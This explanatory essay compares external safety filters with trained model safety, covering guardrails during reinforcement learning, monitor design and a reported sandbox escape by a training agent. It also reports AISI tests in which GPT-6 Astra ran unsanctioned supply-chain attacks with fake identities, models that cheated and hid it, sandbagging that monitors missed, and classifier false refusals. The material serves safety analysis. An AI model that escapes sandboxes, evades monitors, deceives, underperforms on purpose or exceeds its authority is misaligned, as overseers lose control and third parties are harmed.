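Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard from a small model with about a billion parameters. In their main test, ReGuard read a text description of a simulated road and chose at each step whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each system did all the driving.

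| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models had no training on this task, and newer models may do better. The policy trained on safety ratings is a fairer comparison. The same method reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when the ratings came from the filter with access to the true state, so its weakness was the language model's judgement of which actions were safe.

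Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive, with a guardrail intervening when its monitor detected danger. ReGuard gave the highest success rate for every model. A classifier in the style of Llama Guard, retrained for this road, had the fewest failures, but only because a refusal ended the simulation. Cars using it reached the goal no more often than cars with no guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy to the classifier barely helped, because it predicted danger only one step ahead, too late for the car to turn.

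The other two experiments are weaker evidence. In one, the agent had to bring a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while untrained models of similar or somewhat larger size than ReGuard succeeded with four or five. In the other, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 percent with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, so this experiment mainly tested whether it could word a persuasive warning.

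ReGuard's monitor also missed many unsafe actions, flagging only 56 percent of those from which ReGuard's own fallback policy could not recover. Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail but left the models behind it unchanged, so none of those models had learned to evade the monitor, and the results don't show what would happen if a model were trained for reward behind ReGuard. By the selection argument in the previous section, such a model could come to propose the missed actions much more often wherever they earned more reward.

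### Guardrails active during training

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the text of high-scoring attempts. The grader can be a fixed test or another language model. Any guardrail that acts during an attempt affects what the model learns from that attempt.

OpenAI has described two such safeguards. The first is *containment*, in which the model works in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment that blocks actions such as contacting the live internet. The sandbox is a safety filter in the full sense because a blocked request never takes effect and the attempt continues without it.

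The second is *monitoring*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls and the available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, who are then expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. By late October 2026 it covered all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, as Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

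A monitor that only alerts people doesn't replace the model's action, so it changes what the model learns only if its output is used in the reward or someone stops the run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less sure then that the model will behave as intended. The model therefore does much of its learning behind a filter that may be different in the finished product.

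### What a denied tool call teaches

If a model tries to open a forbidden website and the sandbox denies the call, the training record could contain either the call the model wrote or a refusal that the guardrail put in its place. The same choice between proposed and executed actions produced the four learning tuples described earlier.

For example, a correct answer might earn 1 and anything else 0, with the algorithm comparing each attempt to the average of several attempts at the same task, say 0.4. If the model gives up after the denial, it scores 0.4 below average. Training should then make the model's own call less likely, but if the record contains the guardrail's refusal instead of the call, training makes the refusal less likely, even though the model never wrote it. On-policy learning should therefore use the model's own text, for the same reason that PPO needed the cart's proposed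 command.

Recording the right text doesn't solve everything, because a single score usually covers a whole attempt. If the model gets around the block and then answers correctly, the attempt is 0.6 above average. Every token the model wrote becomes more likely, including the denied call and the workaround. A penalty of 1 for flagged workarounds would change the updates as follows, if the average stays at 0.4:

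| Attempt | Compared with average, no penalty | Compared with average, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after the denial | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gets around the block, monitor flags it | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Gets around the block, monitor misses it | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Penalizing what a monitor flags can thus teach a model to avoid the flag and not the act.

The model's behavior also depends on whether it can see the denial. An error message lets it try a legitimate alternative or a way around the block within the same attempt. A silent substitute, such as a stored copy of a web page in place of the live one, gives the model less indication that there is a block to work around. But it can create action aliasing, because a forbidden request and a permitted one may return the same page. Telling Conrad and colleagues' drones about overrides involved a similar trade-off.

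Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI applies controls during reinforcement learning to discourage deception, attempts to bypass safeguards, and *reward hacking* (earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend).

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI models.

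In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, 卜 describes a review in which someone outside the training team would look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

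Under one guideline, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not be able to see a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade the monitors that read that reasoning. If a grader penalized reasoning that mentioned a plan to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. Graders can still penalize the model's actions, and the guidelines recommend tuning them to penalize models that exploit their test environment.

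The monitor reads the model's reasoning and alerts people, while the grader sets the reward without using that reasoning. This separation is incomplete, because a developer who abandons every run with alarming reasoning still favours models whose reasoning looks harmless. That pressure is probably much weaker than pressure from the reward, since it involves one decision about a whole run instead of an adjustment after each batch of attempts.

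Keeping the two apart is also difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some graders had access to the chains of thought of recent OpenAI models during training, and that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made the same mistake. OpenAI was less concerned about these cases after analyzing them, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

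### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to block access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent was searching for information about a person. Its permitted searches returned nothing useful, and several direct requests to outside services failed. It then sent questions to a public chatbot through a gap it found in the network filtering.

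The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

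The incident alone can't establish that the policy learned to exploit a gap during training, as the Road Runner agent did. The agent could have worked out the whole sequence within one attempt, without any earlier reward for doing so. A large training run also contains so many attempts that even very rare behaviour is likely to appear. If a model tried something once in a million attempts, and training didn't change that rate, ten million attempts would still produce about ten cases.

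OpenAI also stated that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", which counts against the simplest explanation, that the grader rewarded this act. Training could still have contributed. Rewards for persistence on other tasks could have made the agent more likely to keep looking for a workaround, and the penalty might have been too small or too recent to prevent that.

Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, call for two kinds of experiment after serious incidents. In an *ablation*, researchers remove a suspected cause, such as one set of training tasks, and check whether the behaviour disappears. In *resampling*, they let a model continue many times from the same point. If a version from early in training looked for a way around the block in 3 of 100 continuations and a late version did so in 30, that would be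 good evidence that something in training had strengthened the behaviour. A count of 3 for both versions would suggest that the behaviour was there from the start.

Outside researchers are also studying the question. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months. The first claim they will assess is that "Training did not incentivize subversion", and they plan to publish a separate report on training incentives.

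### Where the comparison with filters is weak

The cart's filter can be exact because the edge is at a known position. Pandya and colleagues also chose tasks in which failure can be measured by a number, such as a distance or a sum of money. They acknowledge that ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports unsafe outcomes, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. They also acknowledge that each guardrail enforces one fixed rule. But whether chemistry advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, so nobody can compute the set of safe replies. Without that set, nobody can check whether a guardrail meets the two conditions in Oh and colleagues' theorem, so we can't rely on the theorem to show that filtering preserves performance.

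The number of possible actions also makes the chance of a gap hard to calculate. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible texts of just 20 tokens. A developer can test a guardrail on only a tiny fraction of them, and can't count the unsafe ones that would earn more than safe behaviour, which the formula requires. However, a language model treats similar texts similarly, so a penalty for one flagged reply also affects related replies the monitor has never checked. The penalty might make the model less likely to do the harmful thing in any wording, or only less likely to use that wording. The formulas for the cart can't predict which, but testing the model with its classifiers switched off would give some indication.

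The biggest difference from the cart may be that a language model can reason about its guardrail. The cap affects the cart's policy only through its rewards. A language model may have read about sandboxes and monitors in its training text, and it can apply that knowledge to a filter it has never encountered. In one example published by OpenAI, a model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. Before deciding to obey, it considered in its reasoning whether there was any penalty and whether anyone could find out, and it noted that its tool calls would be visible.

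This ability changes the earlier estimate of how hard a gap is to find, which assumed that the agent explores at random. The agent in September used each failed request to choose the next one and completed a long sequence of steps in a single attempt. A reasoning model may therefore need no training against a guardrail to find its first gap, although reward could then make it use that gap more often.

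*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI tests its containment by having its strongest models attack the boundaries of the training environment. These agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Like counterexample-guided repair, which it resembles, this procedure cannot guarantee that it has found every gap, because there are too many possible actions to search.

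## Should safety sit in an external filter or in the model itself?

Suppose a developer wants a language model that won't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The developer can add a guardrail that blocks dangerous requests and replies, or train the model to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on each. A filter protects only when it is running, and some robot policies crashed without theirs. Trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it is used, but further training can change it.

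### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The difference is a set of guardrail classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers.

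When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. In robotics terms, this is a replacement filter, but its fallback can still do much of the job.

The two releases strongly support external filters, because Anthropic can choose different protections for different users without retraining the model. For example, its planned programme for biomedical researchers removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones. If training had erased the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, Anthropic would have had nothing extra to offer these researchers.

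Testers can also attack the classifiers separately, and engineers can fix them without side effects elsewhere in the model. Anthropic made Fable's classifiers stricter than it would like and planned to narrow them after launch. These classifiers extend ones that Anthropic already ran on earlier models, so work on one filter can benefit several models.

Trained behaviour is harder to correct. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They found that deleting the examples that show a bad habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. They traced two habits of a Gemini model, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed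 the habits, but dropping the prompts did not.

Easy updates also have a drawback, because a safety test done at launch may soon be out of date. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio repeatedly gives models the same 542 biology prompts. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts jumped from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. Either a looser classifier or a change to the model could explain the jump, and an outside tester can't easily tell which.

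### What classifiers block and what they cost

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, were trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On 10,000 artificial *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), they cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

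The next version, from January 2026, uses two stages. A check that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic reported that this system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and used one fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that processes every exchange in full.

Part of the saving comes from *probes*, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input. OpenAI added similar classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Probes need little compute because the main model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. But different models represent the same idea differently internally, so a developer generally has to fit a separate probe to each one. A filter that uses probes therefore loses some of the advantage of working across many models.

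Fable's launch tests are closer to a direct comparison of one model with and without its filter. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, but nobody tried to evade them. In separate tests, an external partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message requests.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that works on many different requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

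Fable's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but most of those sessions could still be harmless. Suppose the rate is 4 percent and 1 session in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse. Out of 1,000 sessions, the classifiers would flag 40, and at least 39 of those would be harmless. A stricter filter would catch few additional attackers and interrupt many more ordinary users.

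### What a filter may lack the context to judge

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) tested six model setups on a question about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells to make clinical samples easier to analyse. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, including its predecessor, Opus 5, whose answer a molecular biologist graded at 75 percent. One question can't establish a rate of false refusals, but it does illustrate how they can hinder a legitimate user.

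Another false alarm affected people defending against an attack. Hugging Face, an AI platform, tried to use Claude models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails mistook Hugging Face's reverse engineering for an attempt to exploit a weakness. The company then turned to *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

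Investigators and attackers may examine the same malicious code in the same way, so the difference lies in their purpose and in whose systems are involved. A model in the middle of a long task could use its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions to decide whether the next step is appropriate. A filter that checks one message for dangerous content has less information.

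Context matters even more when the danger comes from the model exceeding its authority, because the same command may be permitted on one computer and forbidden on another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls model alignment (training a model to behave as intended) "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI still monitors the model, but aims for there to be little misbehaviour to catch.

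A filter can also read the whole conversation, but this takes more compute. Neither a filter nor a model can verify from text alone that a user is a biologist, so Anthropic's access programmes check users beforehand.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its safety overview for Astra explains that the model can refuse a broader range of requests when OpenAI's systems flag a user as potentially high risk. Systems outside the model judge the risk, and the model determines how to apply that judgement to each request.

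Relying on the model's own judgement also means relying on behaviour that is hard to verify. AISI looked for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and found that every model it tested for this attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. AISI concludes that detecting it will probably require robust monitoring.

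### Models tested without their classifiers

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, while other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so its actions had no real effect. AISI disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block unsanctioned activity, to measure what the model would attempt without intervention.

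The evaluation tested whether the model would attack outside targets. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

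Unclear instructions don't fully explain Astra's attacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI also ran a version whose instructions explicitly limited the model to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

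These results don't measure how much the classifiers help, because there is no matching run with the classifiers on. If they stopped nine out of ten attacks, the rate would fall from 29.2 to 2.9 percent. But a classifier's score on single messages can't give the real figure, because a model may try another route after a block, as OpenAI's agent did in September.

The results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In OpenAI's simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. AISI instead built scenarios around a known kind of failure, so both findings can be true. The share of completed attacks also depends on skill, although AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall.

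Either result could also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI calls this its main limitation, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its alignment evaluations.

An incident two months earlier happened outside a simulation, while AISI was running cyber tests on models with their classifiers turned off and access to the open internet. AISI says these conditions do not reflect how the public uses the models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

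The numbers raise doubts about how much a general safety assessment can predict, because Anthropic's automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. They don't show that Mythos is eight times as dangerous as Sol, since AISI traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

A third test measured ability instead of restraint, because the testers asked the models to attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, again with safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

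The network had no security staff responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, a single request that gets past the safeguards can now do much more harm than with an earlier model.

### Later training can undo safe behaviour

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found this in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, even when the new training data were harmless and nobody intended the change. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to fit the new examples, and if none of them involves a dangerous request, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse such requests. A company that adapts a model for customer service could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

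A developer can retest an adapted version of a closed model and run its own filter around it, but can do neither for an open-weight model once someone has downloaded the parameters. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

Recent tests support his concern. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team studied several open-weight models about as capable as frontier models and found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent.

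The standard argument for training safety into the model is that the safety remains where no filter runs. This holds when the user does not want to remove it, as with a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. But ordinary safety training protects little better than a deletable filter against someone determined to misuse the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers have therefore looked for safety that is harder to remove. Researchers usually measure this *tamper resistance* by how many steps of further training it takes to bring the dangerous ability back. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, trained refusals fail after a few steps. A method that prepares a model for such attacks during training lasted hundreds of steps on an 8-billion-parameter model.

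*Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes a different approach, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers removed text about *dual-use* topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The University of Oxford reports that the filter, which combined keyword blocklists with a classifier, removed about 8 to 9 percent of the data. The filtered models did just as well on standard tasks as unfiltered ones and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject.

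This filter acts on the training data, so the finished model needs no program to check its answers. But the filter only keeps the model from learning dangerous information and doesn't teach it good judgement. The researchers found that a filtered model could still use such information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The model may therefore still need a guardrail on its tools.

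A newer study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It applied the idea to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters made them worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, while they stayed about as good on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

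But further training restored the lost performance, and even for the largest models this cost only about $80 in computing, given access to relevant data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited this kind of filtering to justify releasing their models' parameters.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different kinds of models and tested different abilities, and one counted steps while the other counted money. A high step count can give a false sense of security, because a step on a small model costs very little. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering in open-weight biological models slows or deters an adversary but doesn't block one. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, so removing them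 may take less skill as well as less money.

### Layers that fail together

The case for using both an external filter and a model trained to be safe is that one may catch what the other misses. OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to find and disrupt abuse. Guerra argues more generally that developers should assume people can get around any single measure.

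How much a second layer helps depends on whether the two fail in the same cases. Let p be the probability that the model complies with a dangerous request, q the probability that the filter misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two failures. Then

probability that both fail = pq + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

If each layer fails on 1 percent of dangerous requests, the results are

| Correlation ρ | Both layers fail |
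|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the two layers' failures makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the layers were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing. Testing each layer separately gives its failure rate but not the correlation, so a developer also has to test them together.

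The model's failures and the filter's are probably somewhat correlated. The two may have learned from similar text, so an unusually phrased request could get past both. Attackers also keep trying until a request gets past every layer, rather than choosing requests at random. And anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can defeat both protections by removing the filter and retraining the model.

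Subtle bad behaviour may be the hardest for a monitor to catch. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the model underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, so the trained behaviour and the monitoring failed on the same tasks. Deliberately weak work can look like an honest failure, and it may contain no forbidden action for a filter to block.

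Developers can make the filter and the model less likely to fail together by training the filter on requests that got past the model, or by giving the two layers different information. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. In AISI's July incident, the classifiers were off and the models' restraint had failed, but security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A persuasive explanation from a model wouldn't change that signal, but the alert came only after some of the harmful actions.

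Some layers don't involve the model. RAND's strategy against biological attacks includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. For AI agents, AISI suggests that developers may need sandboxing and monitoring in addition to classifiers, but warns that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.
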